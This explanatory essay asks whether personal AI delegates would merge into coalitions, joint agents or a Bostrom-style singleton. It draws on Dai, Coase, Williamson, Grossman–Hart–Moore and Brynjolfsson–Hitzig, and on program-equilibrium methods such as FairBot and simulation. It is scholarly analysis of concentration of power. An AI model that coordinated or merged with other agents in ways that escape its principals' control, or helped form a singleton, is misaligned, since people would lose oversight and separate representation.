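# Incentives for personal AI delegates to merge into coalitions or a single agent

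## Personal AI delegates and the ways they could combine

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent tasked with acting in one person's interests. That person is the delegate's principal, the term in economics and law for someone who has another act on their behalf. Some proposals for the long-run future give every human a delegate with abilities well beyond any human's, which would bargain, vote and sign agreements for them. The appeal is that power would stay spread among all people. But it might not, because agents that can bargain with each other can also agree to combine, either for one deal or permanently. In the extreme, a single agent could replace them all. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence on whether its delegates would stay separate comes mostly from theory and from firms, legislatures and states.

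### One delegate for each person

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off than a ban or a free-for-all would. Such deals rarely happen because of transaction costs, the costs of finding, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing a deal, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Krier expects AI agents to cut those costs drastically. Each person would have a "personal advocate" that learns that person's circumstances over many conversations and deals with other people's agents in a split second. In his example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's agent works out whether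 paying or taking a detour is cheaper. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the road, the agents drop the price. On matters he thinks money should not settle, such as the character of a neighbourhood, the agents would cast equal votes instead of bids.

The design already includes ways for agents to combine. Homeowners who face a developer could pool their agents in a bargaining club, where each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agents of 10,000 residents near a factory could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name one price for the extra pollution. Krier calls the briefest of these groups "flash coalitions". He welcomes them because people with small and scattered interests have usually lost to concentrated wealth for lack of an easy way to organise. But agents that join a coalition this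 quickly can also stay in it. Krier himself likens the residents' coalition to a union, and unions tend to last.

Krier keeps a state above the agents as "framework guarantor". Its courts enforce the agents' contracts, its laws define who owns what to begin with, and it forbids acts whose harm no payment could cover, such as releasing an engineered pathogen. An agent therefore serves its user only within the law and the terms of the company that supplies it, and the law takes priority over those terms. Krier concedes a weakness, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. People with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. They lack commitment, the ability to bind one's later conduct so that others can rely on it, which two neighbours can get from a court. Krier proposes open records and automated auditing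 for the state, which give it more to lose by breaking a promise but cannot stop it from doing so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need without any system rebelling. One of the six ways it lists to strengthen human influence is to have delegates that advocate for people "with high fidelity" and keep up with the competition. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes in more detail how delegates could work. They negotiate through a neutral mediating system that can receive confidential information without passing it on, then return to their principals with a proposal. One person might use several delegates for different purposes, and some delegates might represent groups,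 so having one delegate for each human is a choice about how to organise the technology.

### Corporations and states will have AIs too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that giving individuals AI representatives would solve the problem. Corporations and states also pursue goals. If they do not get AI representatives, someone has to explain why individuals have the technology but the organisations that spend most on it do not. If they do, the strength of each representative will depend on what its principal spends on computing, perhaps with some minimum for every citizen.

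Kulveit thinks this would be worse than the present, in which a large company already hires the better lawyers. Today both sides think with human brains, and an outsider can still outwit a company where it can do no better than the best person inside it. Once the thinking runs on computers, an individual's cheap model may face the most expensive one on the market. Companies also lose information and time in coordinating their staff, and AI would remove this handicap, which individuals never had. Even if everyone's AIs were equally strong, a corporation's many AIs could share information and strategy freely, while individuals' delegates, each with a different person's goals, would face a collective action problem. All would gain from acting together, but each would have a reason to leave the effort to the others or to hold out for better terms.

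Two experiments provide some evidence on how unequal strength between agents affects their deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's own models traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. In two parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the stronger or the weaker of two models. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, and the choice of model again affected the negotiating outcome more than people's instructions did. Trading household goods with colleagues is very different from a dispute with a corporation, and the size of the gap may not carry over, but its direction matches what Kulveit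 expects.

There is less evidence on coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A company can arrange its agents in a hierarchy, but the delegates of separate people are peers by design. Better models may overcome this weakness, and they would have to for flash coalitions to work at all.

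Krier expects agents to become so cheap that wealth hardly matters, and he would have governments issue vouchers so that everyone has at least a basic one. Kulveit's objection concerns the gap between that basic agent and what a corporation can buy.

A delegate outmatched by a corporation can join forces with other delegates. Delegates that pool their computing budgets can run a better negotiator than any of them could alone, and if they pool information, each learns what the corporation has offered the rest. The corporation also loses more when they all refuse a deal than when one does. This defensive reason to combine is separate from Wei Dai's 2008 argument that merging could be more efficient than trading, even for agents with no common opponent. It may also push delegates beyond a loose alliance, because the corporation can try to buy off one member with a private deal. Members who fear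 this will want promises that are harder to break, and a merger leaves no separate member to buy off.

Kulveit does not recommend that course. He still thinks delegates would help at the margin, but looks to institutions for the rest, "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". With such a state behind them, individuals would have much less need for their delegates to band together for protection. But *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that one would arise without effort. It compares a state that lives off AI-generated revenue to oil-rich states that depend little on their citizens' taxes and are less accountable to them. It adds that automated police and armies cannot refuse orders as human ones sometimes do.

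### From a contract to a singleton

Delegates could combine to very different degrees. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines live on the same street and each has a delegate. A haulage company wants to run lorries past their houses at night, and the law lets residents refuse. Ruth has a child with asthma and wants no lorries. Omar works nights and doesn't much mind the noise. Ines would like to be paid for allowing them.

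The loosest way for the neighbours to combine is to sign a single contract. Their delegates agree that for one year none of them will sell night access separately, and that they will split whatever the company pays. Each neighbour still decides everything else through a delegate that answers to that neighbour alone. The commitment comes from the damages a delegate owes if it breaks the contract early. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents built on language models draft and negotiate their own contracts. The paper reports that they do poorly in asymmetric settings in the accompanying bargaining test.

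If the year goes well, the delegates may keep meeting to consult on parking, electricity tariffs and council proposals, and to share what they learn. They would then be a standing coalition, a group of delegates that coordinate by agreement but remain separate agents. Each still decides case by case whether to go along, and Ruth can withdraw with her property and her delegate intact. But the others keep what her delegate told them, and her outside option (what she gets if she refuses to join or leaves) may be worse than before if the company has grown used to dealing with the group.

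A bloc is a coalition whose members always vote or bargain as one. Suppose the three delegates choose a position by majority and then all follow it. If Omar and Ines want the lorries, Ruth's delegate has to bargain for them even though Ruth does not want them, and any two neighbours who agree control all three votes. Her delegate might still judge the bloc worth joining because she will win on other matters, though whether its duty of loyalty to her allows this is a separate question. Ruth can quit, since her delegate still exists and still has the information about what she wants, but she cannot take back votes already cast. The members will probably also have set a penalty for quitting, because if anyone could leave before an awkward vote, the group would no longer be sure to act as one.

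In a merger, one agent replaces all three delegates, takes over their resources and information, and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. To define such a combination, theorists represent each person's goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Since most acts have uncertain results, an expected-utility agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. For example, a promise by the company to stop at midnight might have a utility of 6 for Ruth if the company keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. If her delegate puts the chance that the company will keep it at 80 per cent, the promise has an expected utility of 4.8 for her.

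Not every set of preferences fits this form. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists four conditions, originally from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that together guarantee a fit. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in a circle. No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. And if the agent prefers one gamble to another, adding the same chance of the same third possibility to both must not change that preference.

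The joint agent can then multiply each founder's utility by a weight, which sets how much that utility counts in the joint agent's goal, and add up the results. The sums below use invented utilities for the three neighbours.

| Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Equal weights | Ines 60%, the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No night lorries | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Lorries until midnight, moderate payment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
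| Lorries all night, full payment | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Lorries all night, part of the payment lost in fees | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The last row is not Pareto optimal, because avoiding the fees would help Omar and Ines without making Ruth worse off. The other three rows are all Pareto optimal, so the choice among them depends on the weights. Equal weights give lorries until midnight, while a weight of 60 per cent for Ines gives lorries all night. Doubling every number in Ruth's column would also double her influence on the sum without changing her preferences, so the founders have to settle scales and weights together.

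After the merger, the joint agent makes the decisions. The neighbours agreed on the weights it uses, but they have no further say unless the founding terms provide for it, and Ruth no longer has her own delegate to object to a particular decision. To leave, she would need a new delegate, her share of the pooled resources, and some assurance about the information held by an agent that serves two other people.

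Today's agents are far from this. They do act for users; for example, the product described in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) negotiates people's bills by phone. But they have no readable utility functions to combine. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six language models' numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They found inconsistencies too large for any single utility function to summarise faithfully.

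A joint agent for one street would be one of a great many agents. The extreme case is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Successive mergers could produce a singleton if a joint agent absorbed or came to dominate all the others.

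A standing coalition of delegates could also become a singleton without any of them merging. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check on each other, the rest do better by adopting it too. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the result is a singleton.

A singleton can also contain any number of independent agents with goals of their own, so it doesn't have to be one mind. A world dictatorship would count, and so would a democratic world republic. A worldwide version of Krier's framework guarantor could therefore be a singleton if it had the powers in Bostrom's definition, even while every delegate under it served its own principal. The inhabitants, their representatives, or a machine might make a singleton's decisions, depending on its constitution.

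A singleton of any kind is harder to undo than the smaller combinations. Bostrom observed that when a single state goes bad, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton has no such neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, based on the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He added that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised kinds harder to establish.

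## Why merging could cost less than trading

Bostrom expected a singleton because of a historical trend. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the mailing list SL4, reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs. He started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they stay separate and trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when someone acting for others pursues different ends or must be watched. For instance, a manager in the merged company may care more about promotion than profit, and the owners have to pay people to check on managers.

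Dai then asked what would change if the two companies were AIs. For them, merging would mean creating a joint agent that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. The argument runs as follows:

1. AIs that trade with each other still pay transaction costs.
2. Companies that merge pay agency costs for as long as the merged company lasts.
3. AIs that merge escape those costs, because they only have to verify once, while the joint agent is under construction, that it will pursue the agreed goal.
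4. Merging therefore lets AIs keep more of the gains from cooperation, so any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Most of this argument depends on the single verification. Dai thought it would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, but he did not say how the founders would do it. He also left out the difficulty of agreeing on the weights. Because that agreement governs everything afterwards, each founder has more reason to hold out for better terms than in any single deal about lorries.

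Some minds may be impossible to merge in this way. Dai suggested that if they can modify themselves, a group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. That process might stop short of a singleton, because when only two groups remain, there is no third party left. He also acknowledged that he was treating an intelligent agent as a function maximiser, a view he had criticised before. He replied that once a mind has satisfied the goals that don't fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, the description may fit its work on the remaining goals well enough.

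### Why companies stop growing

Economists have been asking a version of Dai's question about companies for almost ninety years. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase, whose later work on bargaining Krier builds on, asked why companies exist if markets work so well. He answered that every market exchange has transaction costs, which an employer saves by telling staff what to do. But directing people gets harder as a company grows, so the company expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying from outside.

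Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea from the 1970s onwards, explained why some market dealings cost much more than others. Suppose a battery maker builds a factory for batteries that fit only one company's cars. Once the factory is built, the car company can demand a lower price, because the batteries are worth little to anyone else. Economists call this hold-up. The battery maker can foresee this, so it builds a smaller factory or none. A contract covering every possible dispute would solve the problem, but nobody can write one. If one company owns both businesses, no separate buyer can demand a lower price. Delegates could face hold-up too, for example if one spent heavily adapting its systems to work with another's.

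This raises the opposite question of why a single giant company doesn't do everything. Such a company could leave its divisions alone except where stepping in brought a net gain, so it would never do worse than the separate companies and would sometimes do better. Williamson called this selective intervention and argued that large companies cannot manage it, because nobody can rely on a head office's promise to step in only when it should. The head office can shift costs onto a division's accounts and so shrink its manager's bonus, and a manager who expects this works less hard. A manager who no longer owns the machines may also wear them out to improve this year's figures.

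A joint agent might succeed at selective intervention where head offices fail. If its founders have verified its goal, it gains nothing by cheating one of them. It could handle Ruth's private affairs just as her own delegate did, and coordinate the three neighbours only where their affairs affect one another. In effect, Dai argues that a large organisation can work like small ones where that is better, once nobody inside it has interests of their own. But if the founders' check missed something, Ruth would no longer have a separate delegate to notice it.

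Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, found that merging still has a cost even when the head office is honest. Contracts can't cover every case, so someone must have the right to decide what happens to an asset in the cases they leave out. In their theory, ownership is that right. An owner can walk away from a failed negotiation and keep the asset, so the owner gets a larger share of what it earns and has a stronger reason to invest effort in it. When one party buys out another, the buyer's incentive rises but the seller's falls, so ownership should go to the party whose effort matters most.

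The theory applies awkwardly to Dai's merger. Grossman, Hart and Moore assume a seller who stays on with their own interests and has less reason to work hard. In Dai's merger the original AIs hand everything over, so there may be no such seller, but their principals remain. Once an agent that also serves Omar and Ines controls Ruth's house, Ruth may put less effort into improving it, or into explaining what she wants, because she can no longer take the benefit elsewhere. The merger would then remove the agency costs among the AIs but leave an incentive problem with the people.

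### Copies that serve one person

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai noticed that AIs could avoid most agency costs without merging. He considered companies staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many industries would be more efficient with larger companies, because fixed costs are spread over more output, networks become more useful as they grow, and monopolies in different industries can stop overcharging each other.

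An invented example shows the last effect. One monopoly makes engines and another puts them into boats, both at no cost, and the number of boats sold is 12 minus the price of a boat. If each company sets the price that maximizes its own profit, boats sell for 9 and the two companies earn 27 in total. If they merge, the combined company earns 36, and customers benefit too because the price falls to 6.

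Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point because, as Dai put it, the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. He attributed most of this cost to people wanting different things. If every worker is an AGI trying to do what the chief executive intends, there is no office politics, no need for audits, and no hiding of information between departments. The workers could all be copies of one AGI and would not need explicit utility functions, which matters because Ford and colleagues found none in today's language models. Considering only an economy's output, Dai could see no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. He thought some countries might reach the same conclusion and nationalise all their productive resources under one AGI, which would let them out-compete countries that did not.

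This argument supports very large organisations run by one person or a small group. It has little bearing on delegates, who serve different people. But it strengthens Kulveit's objection, and therefore the defensive reason for delegates to combine, because copies that already share a principal don't need to negotiate how to weight different principals' interests.

### A model of central and local control

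*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to the effects of very capable AI. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what they would add on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time.

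The comparison depends on two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), is the factor by which the return on effort rises when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one, and is at least 1. The second, α (alpha), is between 0 and 1 and measures how well a manager can do without headquarters. It is the return on her effort when she works alone with her café, divided by the return when she works with headquarters and the same café.

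Call the return with headquarters and one café v. Leaving out a term for all three parties working together, which is the same under both arrangements, a manager's incentive to invest is:

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own café

The fractions come from the order of joining. In one order out of six, a manager joins when only headquarters is there and adds what the two can do together. In half of the orders, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can do alone, which is nothing if she doesn't own her café. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return on effort by more than 60 per cent. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership produces more in total.

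Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then extend the model to N units and a headquarters that can process only K of them at a time, so that it gets the gains from coordination only for those K. If the units are alike, central ownership is more efficient when λ is greater than (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). For ten units, the value that λ has to exceed is:

| α | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 1.24 |
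| 0.5 | 3.22 | 1.61 |

With α at 0.2, doubling the capacity of headquarters from five units to ten halves the required gain from coordination, from about 2.49 to about 1.24. When N is very large, the threshold is close to (N/K)(1 + α), so for a given α it depends on the share of units that headquarters can handle. If α is 0.2 and coordination doubles the return on effort, the condition holds only if headquarters can handle more than 60 per cent of the units. A joint agent that replaced everyone's delegates would then have to keep up with the affairs of most of humanity.

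These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may still produce more when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort.

The model also rules out the two managers teaming up without headquarters, although separate delegates could do so. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not work out what happens if the managers can team up, but their rules allow a rough calculation. Suppose that two managers who own their cafés get the same factor λ from running them together, and that neither otherwise makes the other more productive. The threshold then becomes (1 + 2α)/(1 − α), which raises it from 1.6 to 1.75 when α is 0.2, and from 2.5 to 4 when α is 0.5. Delegates that can do well without a centre and can coordinate directly therefore have much less need of one.

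### Knowledge that can move

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of which nobody can put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this point in their model, where local ownership always produces more than central ownership if a manager cannot pass on her knowledge and her café is worthless without it. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café if its manager is absent from the negotiation, while the manager loses her fallback and some of her reason to invest.

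They expect AI to weaken this protection, partly by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy and partly by raising K. They point to precedents in retail. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central buyers decided what each store stocked. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017.

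These figures fit the theory, but they cannot show that better information caused the change, because private equity firms also bought up many small businesses in these years. Delegates would also have to build the headquarters that the café chain has from the start. But a delegate's knowledge is more exposed than a café manager's, because what it has learned about its principal's circumstances over many conversations is already in a form that another machine could copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always struggle to learn highly idiosyncratic preferences perfectly. To that extent, Ruth would keep knowledge that a joint agent needs from her.

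In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. Staff at a franchise's headquarters know much about marketing and supply chains that local managers don't, while many of the managers' tasks are already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes the headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify coordinate huge numbers of small sellers while each seller still makes its own business decisions. His argument depends on wide access to capable AI, which he expects because earlier computing technologies spread quickly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but think central control will still be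 more attractive where local decisions strongly affect one another.

Delegates might be able to coordinate without merging by using a platform like Goldfarb's, which could match offers and enforce deals while each delegate kept its own goal. The platform's owner would have considerable power over them, but that is a different danger from the delegates becoming one agent.

### If contracts get cheaper too

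Dai's comparison assumes that trading AIs still face the same transaction costs as companies. Krier's whole proposal depends on those costs collapsing. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to reduce them dramatically. Much of the work behind these costs now takes human time, and an AI can do it at very low marginal cost. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them months early. By Coase's reasoning, lower transaction costs favour small, separate parties, because they can buy from each other what they would otherwise have to organise within one firm.

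Cheap agents also make better markets possible. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching two groups such as workers and employers. One side makes offers, and the other provisionally holds the best offer so far and rejects the rest, until no one has an offer left to make. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Few job markets use the procedure because people would have to rank a vast number of options, but an agent with data on a person's preferences could produce the ranking. This would capture some of the benefits of central coordination while leaving every party with its own agent and its own goals.

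Shahidi and colleagues expect some frictions to remain. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers get more applications than they can handle. Sellers facing clever buying agents may make their prices harder to compare. The chapter also explicitly excludes superintelligence, so its predictions concern much weaker agents than the delegates in the long-run proposals.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) supports both sides. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shopping agents to bring markets closer to the frictionless ideal of economic theory. But they also note that the obstacles to unlimited company growth seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and most dislike work, whereas AIs exchange information almost instantly and developers could design them not to shirk. In a related 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, companies merge and split their capabilities.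 As it gets cheaper to hold different capabilities together, and as different markets come to need similar ones, the model economy shifts suddenly from many specialised companies to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

The same technology lowers the cost of both trading and merging, so the outcome depends on which cost falls faster. Suppose it costs £1,000 to build and verify a joint agent for the three neighbours, and each deal between separate delegates costs £1. If the joint agent has no running costs, merging pays for itself after 1,000 deals. If AI cuts the cost of a deal to a penny but verification stays at £1,000, merging takes 100,000 deals to pay for itself. If verification also becomes a hundred times cheaper, the figure returns to 1,000. If someone has to keep watching the joint agent at a penny per decision, merging never pays for itself, because it saves nothing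 on each deal.

Cheaper computing would lower only some of the costs on Dai's list. Bargaining and drafting are mostly work that machines can do cheaply. But some deals fail because one side hides how much it wants them, and a faster negotiator can hide this just as well. Merging could avoid this problem if the founders reveal everything when they join, although they have similar reasons to exaggerate when they settle how much weight each founder's goals get.

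Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh, doubts that contracts will become cheap as quickly as the technology allows. In his example, a car manufacturer's AI buys a component from an outside supplier. The AI has to learn what the rest of the company is trying to do, partly from workers who benefit from hiding how productive they could be. It might then negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than any person could understand. Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether they should be liable for something they cannot read. A merger would raise the same question, because Ruth would have to approve founding terms that she might understand no better. She would have to approve them only once, but with far more at stake.

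### Gaps in contracts and delays in signals

Even very capable AIs could not write a contract for every eventuality. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machines add to the situations a contract would have to cover, so distributed agents may need the right to decide for themselves when something unforeseen happens. They count this as a reason for an economy run by AI to stay decentralised. Human businesses fill many of the gaps with informal understandings that hold because both sides value the future relationship. Hadfield and Koh, following earlier economists, call these relational contracts. Today's AI agents may struggle to do the same because they are typically trained for narrow goals and lack the shared norms and means of paying each other that such understandings rely on.

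Gaps in contracts can also be a reason to merge. A contract lists cases and what to do in each, whereas a weighted sum of utility functions ranks all outcomes, including those nobody foresaw when the founders agreed to it. If a new kind of vehicle replaced the lorries, separate delegates might have to renegotiate, while the joint agent could work out how the vehicle affected Ruth, Omar and Ines. To do this, it would need to know how each of them would feel about something they had never considered, so merging would replace gaps in the contract with gaps in the agent's knowledge of their preferences.

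The other physical limit that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss is the time signals take to travel. Financial firms place trading programs close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars must act without waiting minutes for instructions from Earth. Distance therefore favours making decisions locally, but it doesn't require separate goals. A joint agent could put a copy of itself in each location, and all the copies would pursue the same weighted sum. Keeping the copies consistent might be difficult if each learned different things, but delay alone gives delegates no reason to refuse a merger.

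### A dispute over whether AI minds would trade at all

Everything so far compares the costs of two ways for separate agents to cooperate. The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* questions whether advanced AIs would remain separate. It responds to a post by Krier, who argued that people overrate individual intelligence. Running a model costs money, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Krier expected innovation to keep coming from cooperation and competition among many parties.

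The essay attributes trade to human limitations rather than to a law of economics. People trade because they learn slowly, cannot copy what is in each other's heads, and cannot directly verify a promise. An AI that has mastered contract law could pass the skill on by copying the relevant part of its trained network. Prices and contracts would then be as unnecessary between AIs as between the two halves of a brain. The essay also notes that a handful of general models already outperform specialised ones at almost every task, and suggests that all intelligence may eventually be absorbed into one.

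Several readers replied that skills might not transfer so easily. If AIs keep learning on the job by changing their networks, two copies of the same model may drift apart until neither can use what the other has learned. One reader compared the proposal to copying functions between software projects, where the new code takes a lot of work to fit in and may be unsafe. Others argued that an AI always needs to know the details of its task, and that a model given different details for each task is in effect many specialised models. The essay's author thought these details would take up little room, since people become competent in most jobs within three years. A critic suspected that the number of important details would grow at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them.

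The essay's argument only partly applies to personal delegates. If every delegate can acquire every skill, delegates have less reason to trade expertise, but Ruth would still want the lorries gone and Ines would still want to be paid for them. Their delegates would have something to negotiate even if they ran on identical models. One reader replied, similarly, that private information and stated preferences given to only one copy could bring back a world of many agents. Another asked how AIs would verify each other's commitments at all, when any AI that had learned to scam would try to scam as many others as it could.

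## How agents could check each other and build a joint agent

A delegate could deal safely even with a partner that would cheat given the chance, if it could see in advance what the partner would do. People can rarely do this, but software agents might, either by reading each other's code before they act or by building a new agent together, checking it, and handing everything over to it. Game theorists have worked out code reading in detail for simple games. Joint construction is still only a proposal, although Dai's case for merging depends on it.

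### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose Omar and Ines have agreed to charge the haulage company a joint price for night access, and the company then offers each of them a private deal. Their delegates have to answer at the same moment, they only answer once, and no court will enforce the agreement. In this table of invented payoffs, Omar's comes first:

| | Ines's delegate keeps the agreement | Ines's delegate sells privately |
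|---|---|---|
| Omar's delegate keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Omar's delegate sells privately | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ines's delegate keeps the agreement, Omar's gets 5 by selling privately instead of 3. If Ines's delegate sells, Omar's gets 1 by selling too instead of 0. Omar's delegate therefore does better by selling in either case, and so does Ines's. Both sell and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the agreement. Game theorists call keeping the agreement "cooperating" and breaking it "defecting".

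*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing an act. If both players submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. If Omar submitted anything else, Ines's program would defect, and Omar would get 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. The players' promises are binding without a court because each promise is written in the program that the other one reads.

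The weakness of this program is that it requires an exact match. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that cooperation breaks down if one player adds even a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Delegates from different suppliers would have to agree on identical programs.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the matching with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, it might seem that each would wait forever for the other to go first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they don't. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system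 can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes like this:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one cooperates.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. The system can prove line 2, because it follows from how the programs work.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

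The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even rely on different axioms. If its axioms are sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which gets it 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everybody fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

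PrudentBot's extra condition becomes useful when reading code takes effort. Among FairBots, a program that cooperated without checking anyone would get the same payoff of 3 and avoid the effort of the search. If many players switched to it, defecting would become the better choice. PrudentBots defect against programs that skip the check, so a population that includes some PrudentBots can be stable.

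A practical obstacle is that a delegate may be a large neural network, and it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids the need for proofs by having a program simulate its opponent. If two programs always simulated each other, they would never finish. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates without simulating with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, the simulations nest until one hits the 5 per cent case and cooperates, and then every level above copies it. That takes 19 simulations on average.

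Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, because it cooperates 5 per cent of the time. The defector gets 1.2, far less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a fair program based on proof and one based on simulation cooperate with each other, so delegates wouldn't all have to use the same method.

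Simulation gets harder with three players. If every program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which makes about 600 at the tenth level. A program could simulate just one of the others at random, but then it might see Omar defect and be unable to tell whether he was cheating or punishing Ines for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below 0.05, treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game, and simulates everyone in those rounds. The simulated programs get the same list with the beginning cut off, so they have fewer rounds to simulate and the process ends. Without a shared list, simulation cannot produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

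Simulating a delegate could expose private information about the person it represents, a risk that these games leave out. A copy of Ruth's delegate would behave like the original only if it had the same information about her, and whoever ran the copy could question it for as long as they liked. Her delegate could instead submit a small program that governs a single decision, as Tennenholtz's players do, but the others would have to be sure that this program controlled what her delegate did. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs all the programs. Delegates would need a similar computer that none of them could tamper with.

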